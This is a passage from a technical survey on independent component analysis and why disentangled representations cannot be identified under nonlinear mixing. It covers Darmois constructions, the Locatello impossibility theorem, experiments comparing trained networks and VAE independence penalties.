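For a Gaussian factor with unit variance, that second derivative is −1 everywhere. If all factors are Gaussian, D(s) is minus the identity, the product is minus the identity for every R, and every rotation satisfies the condition. For any other smooth density, the second derivative varies from point to point. We can therefore choose a point where the entries of D(s) all differ, even if one factor is Gaussian and its entry is always −1. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues determines its eigenvectors up to order and sign, so R can only be a signed permutation. Two Gaussian factors would have equal entries at every point, so the proof would fail for that pair, though ICA could still separate the remaining factors from them. The proof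 requires smooth densities, which excludes the uniform factors above, but a version that uses the densities' Fourier transforms removes this restriction.

The proof does not use kurtosis. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that the theory requires factors to be non-Gaussian, a weaker condition than non-zero excess kurtosis. Take a factor that equals zero two thirds of the time and otherwise equals √3 or −√3 with equal probability. Its variance is one and its excess kurtosis is exactly zero. Comon's theorem covers two such factors, but an algorithm that uses only kurtosis would measure zero excess kurtosis at every angle. Practical algorithms therefore offer other measures of non-Gaussianity, known as contrast functions. FastICA, for example, can use the mean of log cosh y, which is about 0.357 for this factor and 0.375 for a Gaussian.

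### Running ICA after a Gaussian flow

Esser and colleagues train their flow to output a standard normal distribution. If training succeeds, the output components are like the two Gaussian factors in the table, and every contrast function has the same value in every direction. ICA therefore cannot recover the factors from these components and would return an arbitrary rotation.

Training a flow on the codes can prevent ICA from recovering factors that it could have recovered from the codes directly. In the disc example with uniform factors, ICA recovers position and colour when applied to the codes, but not when applied to the flow's output. The output no longer has the flat distributions that identified the factors' directions, because the flow's training objective favours removing them. Since the flow is invertible, the user can still undo it and run ICA on the original codes.

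An imperfect flow would leave some non-Gaussianity for ICA to find. This non-Gaussianity would depend on where the flow fitted the data badly, so its directions would match the factors only by coincidence. Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly note that many deep generative models start from Gaussian latent variables, which brings back the rotation problem.

### Noise, extra factors and a wrong model

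ICA works well when the mixing is linear. For example, each microphone in a room picks up a weighted sum of the voices, and ICA can separate them. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) describe uses such as removing artefacts from brain recordings and looking for hidden factors in financial time series. It is less certain that ICA works well on latent codes, where the mixing may not be linear.

With additive noise, the model becomes x = As + n, and we cannot recover s exactly even if we know A, because we do not observe n. The noise also contributes to the covariance matrix of x, so ordinary whitening no longer reduces the problem to a rotation. Gaussian noise also weakens the non-Gaussianity that ICA relies on. For example, a uniform factor plus Gaussian noise of the same variance has an excess kurtosis of only −0.3.

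Forré proves that A can be identifiable despite Gaussian noise. The factors must be "Gaussian-free", meaning that none is the sum of some variable and an independent Gaussian. Otherwise we could move the Gaussian part from the factor into the noise without changing the data. A uniform factor qualifies because its range is bounded, whereas any sum with an independent Gaussian has unbounded range. If all factors qualify and A has full column rank, the data determine A and the distributions of the factors up to the usual ambiguities, even if the noise is correlated across measurements. The value of each factor for a given input remains uncertain.

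A similar gap arises when there are more factors than measurements. With three factors and two measurements, each observation is consistent with a line of factor values, so no linear map can recover all three factors. The same problem occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

ICA always returns components, even when the data have no linear decomposition into independent ones. Nelson and colleagues note that this can happen when the data did not come from a linear mixture of independent factors. The algorithm still returns the most non-Gaussian directions it finds, so a user would have to check separately whether those components are independent. Even if they are, the linear model may be wrong.

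### Distances as a bridge to nonlinear networks

A deep network is not linear, so Comon's theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem becomes useful if another assumption first reduces the unknown mixing map to a linear one. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) assume that the mixing map is locally isometric, meaning that a small step in the factors changes the data by a step of equal length, whatever its direction and starting point. Equivalently, the map's Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I everywhere.

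Their simplest example is a white square on a black background. A small shift of a given size changes the image by the same amount wherever the square is, whether the shift is horizontal or vertical. This makes the map from position to image locally isometric, which a classical algorithm called Hessian eigenmaps can exploit. The algorithm finds each image's nearest neighbours, fits flat coordinates to every small neighbourhood and combines them into one set of coordinates. With unlimited data and a locally isometric map, it recovers the factors up to a linear transformation, and ICA removes that transformation if the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian. On 3,000 images with uniformly distributed positions, Hessian eigenmaps gave linear mixtures of the two coordinates and ICA aligned them with the axes.

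The isometry assumption only has to hold for some choice of scale for each factor. If we record horizontal position on a logarithmic scale, equal steps no longer change the image equally, but the theorem still applies because rescaling that factor restores the isometry. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) derives the same limit of at most one Gaussian factor from a related condition on the Jacobian.

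Horan and colleagues also tested the method on eight collections of realistic images generated with StyleGAN2. Each collection varied two known properties, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. In that cat collection, the method's components had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for a regularised autoencoder, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the images well. The method succeeded on all eight collections, while the baseline autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis.

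These conditions were favourable because each collection had only two factors, both uniform, and 3,000 images to cover them. Horan and colleagues warn that sparser sampling can make this kind of algorithm give wrong results, and that such algorithms are hard to run on millions of images. They also point out that locally isometric coordinates can approximate any smooth surface of data to arbitrary accuracy, but they acknowledge that the guarantee requires those coordinates to correspond to the factors we want.

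Some factors do not fit into flat coordinates. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) argues that ICA is the wrong model for data with a non-trivial topology. For example, the direction of a rotating arrow returns to its starting value after a full turn, so a single straight coordinate has to jump at some point in the turn.

### When two training runs should agree

Nelson and colleagues apply the combination of distances and ICA to ordinary trained networks. They begin with statistical identifiability, which means only that two runs produce the same components.

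Split each network into an encoder f, which computes the latent code, and a decoder g, which here means all the later layers. Suppose two runs end with the same outputs for every input, so that g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). If the decoders are invertible, we can solve for the second code:

f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))).

A single map, g followed by the inverse of g′, therefore carries the first run's codes to the second's. Now suppose that neither decoder stretches or shrinks short distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The combined map then changes distances by at most a factor of (1 + L)². If L is zero it preserves distances exactly, and on a convex region only rotations, reflections and shifts do that. If L is small, the map stays close to such a rigid motion, with an error of at most

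c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c depends only on its dimension. Whitening and ICA, applied to each run separately, then remove the rotation and leave a signed permutation plus a small error.

The bound is very loose. For three-dimensional codes, Nelson and colleagues give c as about 18.8. The error bound is smaller than the whole latent space only if L is below roughly 0.0014, so the decoder would have to preserve distances to within 0.14 per cent. The constant does not improve in higher dimensions. The theorem explains why two runs might agree, but only measurements can show how closely runs of real networks agree.

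Their second result concerns structural identifiability, and it needs more assumptions.

| | Two runs give the same components | The components match the true factors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | All optimal runs give the same outputs, which may reconstruct the data imperfectly | The network reconstructs its inputs perfectly |
| Decoder | Smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving | The same |
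| Latent codes | Fill a convex region and vary in every direction | The same |
| ICA | Has a clear best solution, unique up to order and sign | The same |
| Origin of the data | No assumption about factors | Independent non-Gaussian factors, with a smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving mixing map |

The condition on ICA excludes Gaussian codes, for which every rotation is equally good, but it does not require the components to be independent. If position and colour are dependent, ICA may still return the same two mixtures of them in every run, so reproducible components are not evidence for the assumptions in the last row.

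It is hard to say whether real data satisfy those assumptions. Nelson and colleagues consider images of a square that varies in position and size. Moving a large square changes more of the image than moving a small one. After slight blurring, which makes the calculation well defined, the same shift moves the image twice as far in image space when the square is four times as wide. The mixing map therefore only approximately preserves distances, and the approximation gets worse as the range of sizes grows.

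### How closely trained networks agree

Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation is that the distance condition is hard to test. In small autoencoders that compressed handwritten digits to two numbers, they could control it by varying how nonlinear the decoder's layers were. As the decoders came closer to preserving distances, a rigid motion aligned pairs of runs more closely, even where reconstruction was poor.

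For larger networks, they compared pairs of trained models with the same architecture or from the same family. These included the ResNet-18 pair mentioned earlier, Pythia-160M (a small language model), and masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. The table gives the average distance between the two models' codes for the same input, as a fraction of the latent space's diameter.

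| Pair | Best reordering | ICA, then best reordering | Best rigid alignment | Efficiency of ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

The rigid alignment is a rotation with an overall rescaling, fitted using full information about which codes belong to the same input. ICA processes each model's codes separately, and only the final reordering compares them. The efficiency is the fraction of rigid alignment's improvement over reordering alone that ICA achieves without that information.

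ICA reduces the error in every pair of models, but by less than the efficiency percentages suggest. For Pythia, an efficiency of 25 per cent means that the error fell by about 8 per cent, from 0.219 to 0.202. The best pair improved by about 26 per cent. An error of 0.145 of the diameter is still large, because the diameter is the distance between the two most distant codes and typical codes are closer together. Someone who named the components of one model could not safely apply those names to the other.

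Theory predicts that perfectly trained language models of this kind have the same final-layer codes up to a linear map. But the best linear map between the two Pythia models left an error of 0.131. Much of the disagreement between them is therefore not linear, so no choice of axes, whether by ICA or another method, could remove it.

### Recovering known factors

Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA recovers the true factors by training plain autoencoders on four image collections with known factors and applying ICA to the codes. They compared the results with those of the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, two variational autoencoders with extra penalties that encourage independence, and BioAE, an autoencoder with biologically inspired constraints. Modularity measures whether each component carries information about only one factor, and compactness measures whether each factor appears in only one component.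 Both scores are at most one.

| Method | Modularity: Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average modularity | Average compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Autoencoder and ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

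Rotating the codes with ICA raised average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, which is impressive for a step that adds no information. Most of the lead over the specialised methods comes from Shapes3D, a collection of simple rendered shapes. On Isaac3D, the lead over BioAE is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.17. On MPI3D, the only collection of real photographs, ICA raised modularity by just 0.02.

The lower compactness limits how people could use the components. A user can name a modular component, but changing it will not change its factor cleanly if the factor is also spread over other components. Factors may be spread this way because some trace curves through the latent space, and ICA finds only straight axes, so it needs several to follow a curve. The networks also had twice as many latent coordinates as there were factors, which left room for duplicates. Nelson and colleagues skipped whitening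 because it would have amplified noise in the unused coordinates, so the experiment departs from the procedure in their theorem.

The comparison also used labels to select models. For each method, it uses the settings that scored best against the true factors, so all the scores are best cases. The appendix also reports a stronger competitor, QLAE, an autoencoder that restricts each latent coordinate to a small set of values. Its modularity scores on the four collections, in the order of the table, are 0.95, 0.61, 0.71 and 0.78, with an average of 0.76.

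### A test that depends on the axes

The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Some images showed cells in which researchers had disrupted a particular gene. Images from different laboratory plates also differ for technical reasons, and a useful classifier has to detect the disrupted gene on plates it has not seen. Nelson and colleagues trained such classifiers on four versions of the codes: the original codes, whitened codes, whitened codes rotated by ICA, and whitened codes rotated at random.

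This test depends on the choice of axes, unlike the image-quality scores for Gaussian flows. The classifiers are sets of decision trees, and each decision uses one coordinate. Rotating the codes preserves all their information but can make it harder for the trees to use.

For the gene CYP11B1, the classifier's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.663 on the original codes, 0.692 after whitening, 0.709 after whitening and ICA, and 0.678 after whitening and a random rotation. Across the six genes tested, ICA scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher than the random rotation, but only 0.004 to 0.025 higher than whitening alone, which uses the principal axes.

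The gains are modest but consistent, so ICA's axes are more useful than arbitrary ones in a large network trained on real data. Nelson and colleagues go further and conclude that ICA separates biological variation from technical variation. Their evidence is that the quarter of components most useful for detecting a disrupted gene outperformed the rest by 39 per cent after ICA, compared with 29 per cent after a random rotation. This shows that ICA gathers the useful information into fewer components, but not that any one component corresponds to one biological factor, since nobody knows the true factors behind these images.

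## Why independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear

Linear ICA can tell independent, non-Gaussian factors from linear blends of them because the blended components are dependent and closer to Gaussian than the factors. A nonlinear map can produce blends with neither property. For any continuous data, infinitely many nonlinear maps give independent components, and most of those components are mixtures of the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this result to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it slightly in 1999, in the paper that later work usually cites. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen summarises the 1999 finding by calling the solution "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure.

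### Independent components from any data

The Darmois construction replaces each observed variable with its percentile among cases with the same values for all the earlier variables. Doctors do something similar when they convert a child's height to a percentile among children of the same age. Height depends on age, but the percentile is independent of age, because a tenth of children are in the lowest tenth at every age.

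In symbols, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, write it, the components are

y_i = P(X_i ≤ x_i | X₁ = x₁, …, X_{i−1} = x_{i−1}).

Whatever values the earlier variables take, y_i is uniform between 0 and 1, so the components are independent.

Suppose the disc's position s₁ and colour s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. When x₁ is at most 1, the probability of a smaller sum is x₁²/2, which gives y₁. Among all discs with the same x₁, the colour is uniform between 0 and x₁, so y₂ = x₂/x₁. (Similar formulas hold when x₁ is above 1.)

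| Position s₁ | Colour s₂ | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Although y₁ and y₂ are exactly independent, each depends on both position and colour. Both components change between the first two rows, which differ only in position, and between the first and third, which differ only in colour. Over all discs, y₁ has a correlation of 0.70 with each factor, while y₂ has a correlation of 0.67 with colour and −0.67 with position.

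The mixing in this example is linear and the factors are uniform, so linear ICA would recover position and colour. But Comon's theorem covers only linear unmixing maps, so its guarantee does not extend to a fully flexible map fitted to the same data, even though the true mixing is linear.

Taking the variables in the other order happens to recover the factors. The percentile of x₂ is s₂, and among discs with the same x₂, the percentile of x₁ is x₁ − x₂, which is s₁. But we can't tell from the distribution of x which order recovers the factors and which returns mixtures. The coupling layers of a normalizing flow can express both solutions. Apart from separate rescaling of the coordinates, the solution that recovers the factors holds x₂ fixed and shifts x₁ by an amount that depends on x₂. The other holds x₁ fixed and shifts and rescales x₂ by amounts that depend on x₁.

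The Darmois map and the linear map back to position and colour also have the same likelihood. At the first disc in the table, y₁ rises with x₁ at a rate of 0.8 and y₂ rises with x₂ at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The Darmois map's Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of these rates, which is 1. The linear map's determinant is also 1, so with a uniform target both maps assign the same density to this disc, and likewise to every other disc. In general, the rate at which y_i rises with x_i is the conditional density of x_i, and the product of these densities is p(x), so a Darmois map always fits the data perfectly. If we convert each uniform component into a standard normal one, the map also reaches the minimum of the Gaussian loss that Esser and colleagues use for latent codes.

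The construction only rescales the first variable in the order, so any observed variable can count as an independent component if we put it first. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) calls this conclusion absurd. In a latent code, for example, a polysemantic neuron placed first would count as an independent component while still responding to the same jumble of features. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that we can also compute almost any function of the data, put that first, and construct the remaining components to be independent of it.

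Gresele and colleagues add that the construction gives independent components even if the factors are dependent. If most red discs sit on the left, position and colour are dependent, but a flexible network can still reach a total correlation of zero. A total correlation of zero is therefore not evidence that the factors are independent. In this example, the components can't match the factors one for one, because the components are independent and the factors are not.

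### Maps that move points and keep the distribution

Another way to generate wrong solutions is to apply a measure-preserving map m to a correct one. Such a map moves individual points but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. If a network returns the true factors s, applying m to its output gives m(s), which has the same distribution as s. Any objective that depends only on the distribution of the components therefore has the same value for both.

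Rotating a standard normal distribution is the simplest example, but the rotation angle θ(r) can vary with a point's distance r from the origin. At any given distance, the points are spread evenly around a circle. Rotating each circle by its own angle keeps the points evenly spread, so the distribution doesn't change.

In this example, position and colour are independent standard normal variables, and θ(r) is 45 degrees times r. A disc of average colour starts in the centre and moves to the right.

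| Position s₁ (colour s₂ = 0) | Angle | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 90° | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 135° | −2.12 | 2.12 |

The first component rises and then falls as the disc moves steadily in one direction. The map only rotates circles about the origin, so it preserves area and each point's distance from the origin. Both terms of the Gaussian loss are therefore unchanged for every code.

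This ambiguity is worse for a user than a plain rotation, which leaves attribute directions, such as a beard direction, usable. A radius-dependent rotation bends straight lines into spirals, so an edit that previously changed only position may now change colour by an amount that depends on the starting point.

Similar maps exist for factors that are uniform on a square or cube. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with the construction. It rotates the space around a point inside the cube by an angle that depends on the distance from that point and fades to zero before the rotation reaches the cube's surface. The distribution stays uniform, and repeating this around other centres produces what Buchholz and colleagues call a vast family of spurious solutions.

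Points near the surface do not move. Therefore, even if someone supplied the true position and colour of every disc near either end of either range, an unrestricted nonlinear model could match all of those labels and still mix position with colour in the middle.

### Why non-Gaussian factors do not help

In the linear case, non-Gaussian factors remove the rotations. A nonlinear map can bring them back in three steps: convert each factor separately to a standard normal variable, rotate, and convert each coordinate back to the factor's original distribution. Gresele and colleagues call the result a "rotated-Gaussian" map and write it as

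a(s) = F⁻¹(Φ(R Φ⁻¹(F(s)))).

Here F replaces each factor by its percentile, Φ does the same for a standard normal variable, and R is a rotation. Only R mixes coordinates. The following results are for uniform factors, which F leaves unchanged, and a rotation of 30 degrees.

| Step | First disc | Same colour, different position |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Convert to normal | (−0.524, 0) | (−1.282, 0) |
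| Rotate | (−0.454, −0.262) | (−1.110, −0.641) |
| Convert back | (0.325, 0.397) | (0.134, 0.261) |

As before, changing only the position changes both components. The kurtosis test from linear ICA doesn't detect the mixture, because the last step of the recipe makes each component exactly uniform again, so its excess kurtosis and every other measure of non-Gaussianity are the same as for a true factor.

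*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) makes a small error in its account of the recipe. It gives the determinant of this map's Jacobian as one in absolute value for any factorised density, but this is correct only in special cases such as uniform and Gaussian factors. In general, the absolute value is p(s)/p(a(s)), which varies from point to point. The paper's conclusion that the density of the observed data stays the same still holds, because this is the ratio a map needs to preserve the distribution.

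### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello and colleagues use the same recipe to prove their much-cited impossibility theorem. Let s have two or more factors with a density that is the product of the factors' separate densities. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps f from the space of factors to itself such that

- f(s) has the same distribution as s, and
- ∂f_i/∂s_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

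The second condition means that changing any one factor changes every component. They call two such codes completely entangled.

An orthogonal matrix with a zero entry would leave some component unaffected by some factor, so the proof uses orthogonal matrices without zeros. It starts with a unit vector v whose first entry is √α, with α between 0 and 0.5, and whose other entries are all equal. The matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ then reflects the space across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. With two factors and α = 0.1, its rows are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). By the chain rule, ∂f_i/∂s_j is the entry A_ij multiplied and divided by slopes of the one-dimensional conversions. Those slopes are nonzero almost everywhere, so the derivative is too. Each value of α gives a different map, which produces the infinite family.

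The step from this lemma about factors to a claim about learning is short, and the disc example can illustrate it. In one possible world, position and colour are uniform and the data are x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. In another, the factors are the Darmois components y₁ and y₂, also independent and uniform, and the world produces the data by

x₁ = √(2y₁), x₂ = y₂ √(2y₁)

when y₁ is at most a half, with a matching formula for larger values. The two worlds produce exactly the same distribution of x. A method that sees only x has to return the same answer in both, so if it recovers the factors in one, it returns mixtures in the other.

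For any generative model with a factorised density, the theorem shows that another model fits p(x) equally well but has factors entangled with the first model's. A method that sees only p(x) therefore cannot recover the true factors in both cases. This does not mean that a given method fails on a given dataset. In the example, most people would guess the first world because its formulas are simpler, and a method with a built-in preference for simple maps would correctly choose it. Locatello and colleagues accept this and conclude that a method needs inductive biases, meaning assumptions that favour some solutions over others, in both the model and the data. The model's bias must select some of the many solutions, and the data must be such that the selected solutions are the true ones. Checking the second requirement takes information from outside p(x).

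Requiring a density also limits the theorem to continuous factors. Discrete factors, such as a shape that is either a square or a circle, need their own analysis, but they can have the same problem. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record the first result and whether the two results agree. These two records are also independent and fifty-fifty, though the second depends on both coins. This example relies on the coins being fair. If one lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, the four possible outcomes all have different probabilities, and no invertible recoding into two independent yes-or-no records mixes the coins.

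### Dependent priors fail too

Locatello and colleagues prove their theorem only for factorised densities, but they expect it to extend to others. If it does, replacing independence with an exact specification of how the factors depend on each other would not avoid the problem. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), repeats both the restriction and the expectation.

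*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* contains the extension, and the Darmois construction does most of the work. Apply the construction to the factors themselves instead of the data. It gives an invertible map g such that g(s) consists of independent standard normal variables, even if the factors depended on each other. Rotate these by a matrix M and undo g:

s′ = g⁻¹(M g(s)).

The new variables s′ have the same joint distribution as s, including every dependence among them.

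For example, suppose position and colour are jointly normal with unit variances and a correlation of 0.6, and that we know this exactly. With a rotation by 90 degrees, the recipe gives

s₁′ = 0.75s₁ − 1.25s₂, s₂′ = 1.25s₁ − 0.75s₂.

Both new variables have variance one and their correlation is 0.6, so the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish them from position and colour.

This covers every unconditional prior on continuous factors, that is, any single fixed distribution for the factors of all inputs. A framework by Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) explains why better priors help so little. An ambiguity remains only if the prior allows it and the mixing map can absorb it. An unrestricted nonlinear mixing map can absorb every smooth invertible transformation, so only the prior can rule out ambiguities, and even a fully specified prior has infinitely many measure-preserving maps. If the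 model also leaves the latent distribution open, even more ambiguity remains. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) uses the same framework and describes this larger ambiguity, for general deep latent variable models, as the whole class of smooth invertible maps of the latent space.

The argument also assumes that we have only separate, unrelated observations. If the distribution of the factors changes with something we observe, such as the time of day, then a rival solution has to preserve the distribution at every time of day at once, which is much harder. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) similarly proves that two sufficiently different views of the same factors can be enough where one is not.

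### More data, better optimisation and higher likelihood

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of p(x), as if from unlimited data, so the problem it describes is not caused by small samples. More images would give a better estimate of p(x), but in the disc example even a perfect estimate is compatible with both worlds. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the probabilistic model, not of any method of estimating it.

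A better optimiser doesn't help, because the right and wrong solutions are both global minima of the loss, and an optimiser that always finds a global minimum may return either. Real optimisers reach some minima more easily than others, which could favour the true factors on some datasets. But that would be an inductive bias of the optimiser, and someone would have to show that it suits the data.

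A higher likelihood does not necessarily indicate better factors. As with the Gaussian loss, a noiseless model that fits each component's own distribution falls short of the best possible likelihood only by the total correlation of its components. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* also derives this result. Both solutions in the disc example have independent components, so their total correlation is zero and both reach the best possible likelihood.

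A worse model can even have a higher likelihood than a better one that falls short of the ceiling. In the disc example, the ceiling is an average log-likelihood of zero, because the density of the data is 1 wherever it isn't zero. Suppose one model returns x₁ − 0.9x₂ and x₂. The second component is exactly the colour. The first is s₁ + 0.1s₂, which has a correlation of 0.995 with position. These components are slightly dependent, with a total correlation of 0.05 nats, so the model's average log-likelihood is at best −0.05. The Darmois model, whose components have correlations of about 0.7 with both factors, reaches 0. Choosing between the two by likelihood, on training or new data, would therefore mean discarding the nearly perfect model.

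### Whether the counterexamples are too contrived to matter

One could object that the rival solutions look artificial, since nature is unlikely to produce data by undoing a Darmois construction. Gresele and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that a mixing map that includes a rotated-Gaussian map has to be adapted to the exact distribution of the factors. In the disc example, the rendering process would have to depend on how often each position occurs. After a Darmois construction, the first observed variable depends on only one component, the second on two, and so on, which would also be an odd coincidence in nature.

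Gresele and colleagues then tested whether an existing criterion from causal inference could exclude such coincidences. It compares two averages of log |det J|, where J is the Jacobian of the mixing map. One average weights points by how often they occur, and the other weights all points in the unit cube equally. If the mixing map is not adapted to the distribution of the factors, the two should be equal. But a Darmois construction returns uniform components, for which the two averages are equal by definition, so the false solution always passes. The criterion was designed for cases where one observes both the cause and the effect, but here the method constructs the supposed causes. They conclude that a useful condition has to concern how the separate factors act on the data.

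The disc example also suggests that a wrong solution can be simple. For sums up to 1, it consists of half the square of the sum and a ratio, which a small network can approximate well over most of the range. A preference for simple solutions may still favour the true one in many cases, but only experiments can show how often.

### What the theorem leaves open

Restricting the class of mixing maps can avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the alternative solutions it constructs may fall outside the class. Linear maps are the standard example. A rotated-Gaussian map of uniform factors is nonlinear, so combining it with a linear mixing map gives a nonlinear map, which a linear model can't represent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) already gave a positive result of this kind for a strongly restricted nonlinearity. Buchholz and colleagues extend it to conformal maps, which preserve angles locally,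 in any number of dimensions, subject to conditions on the factors' distributions.

Requiring the mixing to preserve volume, so that it may bend space but not compress or expand any part of it, is not enough either. Buchholz and colleagues prove that this class of maps is not identifiable from unconditional data, even if the distribution of the factors is known. With two factors, suppose every point moves along a contour line of the factors' density, in a flow that preserves area. Each point stays at the same density, so the distribution does not change, but both coordinates of a typical point do. For a standard normal distribution, the contour lines are circles, and the flow rotates each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin.

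## Independence penalties in variational autoencoders and how they performed

Most attempts to learn disentangled representations without labels have used variational autoencoders (VAEs). From 2017 onwards, several research groups changed the VAE's loss to favour independent components more strongly, and reported components that clearly followed single factors, such as the direction a face was looking. Independence cannot identify the factors when the mixing is nonlinear, and later experiments found that luck and something besides independence both contributed to these results.

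### The two terms of the VAE loss

For an input x, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μⱼ(x) and a standard deviation σⱼ(x) for each component. The code z is a random draw from the normal distributions they describe, and a decoder rebuilds x from z. The loss is

L(x) = E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution for this input, q(z|x), from a fixed standard normal distribution p(z), known as the prior. It has a simple formula:

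½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

A component with mean zero and standard deviation one for every input incurs no penalty, but it carries no information for the decoder. If a component instead records the disc's position, with a variance of 0.99 for the means and 0.01 for the noise, its average penalty is 2.30 nats. A noisier version, with variances of 0.75 and 0.25, has an average penalty of only 0.69 nats.

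In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiplied the second term by a constant β greater than one. They used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They expected that limiting the code's capacity and pushing it towards an independent prior would force it to represent the independent factors efficiently. They also warned that independent components are not necessarily disentangled. They chose β either with a score that requires known factors or by looking at the images.

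A large β heavily penalizes information in the latent code. At β = 4, the sharp position component adds 9.2 nats to the loss, and if it improves the reconstruction by less than that, training will tend to blur or drop it.

### Which part each method penalises

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the divergence term to find out which part was responsible for disentanglement. Let q(z) be the distribution of sampled codes over the whole dataset, and qⱼ(zⱼ) the distribution of one component. Multiplying and dividing by these densities inside the logarithm, then averaging over the data, gives

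mean divergence = I(x; z) + total correlation of q(z) + Σⱼ KL(qⱼ(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The last two parts also make up the excess loss of a Gaussian flow. The first part, the mutual information between input and code, measures how much information a noisy code contains about its input. If the position means in the example above are normally distributed, the sampled codes are exactly standard normal, and all 2.30 nats are mutual information.

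β-VAE therefore penalises information about the image along with dependence between components. Chen and colleagues proposed β-TCVAE, which raises the weight of the total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently proposed an equivalent loss, FactorVAE.

| Method | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on each component's own divergence | Additional penalty |
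|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | None |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | None |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | None |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | Covariances between components, and variances other than one |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE use different methods to estimate the total correlation, which depends on the whole dataset. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each component separately across the batch, so a shuffled code might combine the first component of one image's code with the second component of another's. Shuffling removes the dependence between components but keeps each component's distribution. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If it gives a code a 0.8 probability of being real, the estimated density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over real codes gives an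 estimate of the total correlation. β-TCVAE instead computes a biased estimate from the encoder's densities within each batch and needs no second network.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, avoid estimating the total correlation by penalising covariances, which are easy to compute. This is weaker, because uncorrelated components can still be dependent. The covariance of the sampled codes is

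Cov(z) = E[Σ(x)] + Cov(μ(x)),

where Σ(x) is the covariance of the encoder's noise for one input. DIP-VAE-I penalises the covariance of the means μ(x), and DIP-VAE-II that of the sampled codes. DIP-VAE-I also pushes each mean towards a variance of one. Kumar and colleagues warn that this can split one factor across several components when the code has more components than there are factors.

Low total correlation alone does not make a representation useful. Kim and Mnih point out that total correlation is zero when the encoder outputs the prior for every input, even though the codes then contain no information about the image.

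### Early evidence for the penalties

Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation were more disentangled on average. They compared averages over 40 random starts for each value of β, so the finding is of little help in choosing an individual run. They also report that the better half of β-TCVAE runs scored relatively well, but the other half could perform poorly.

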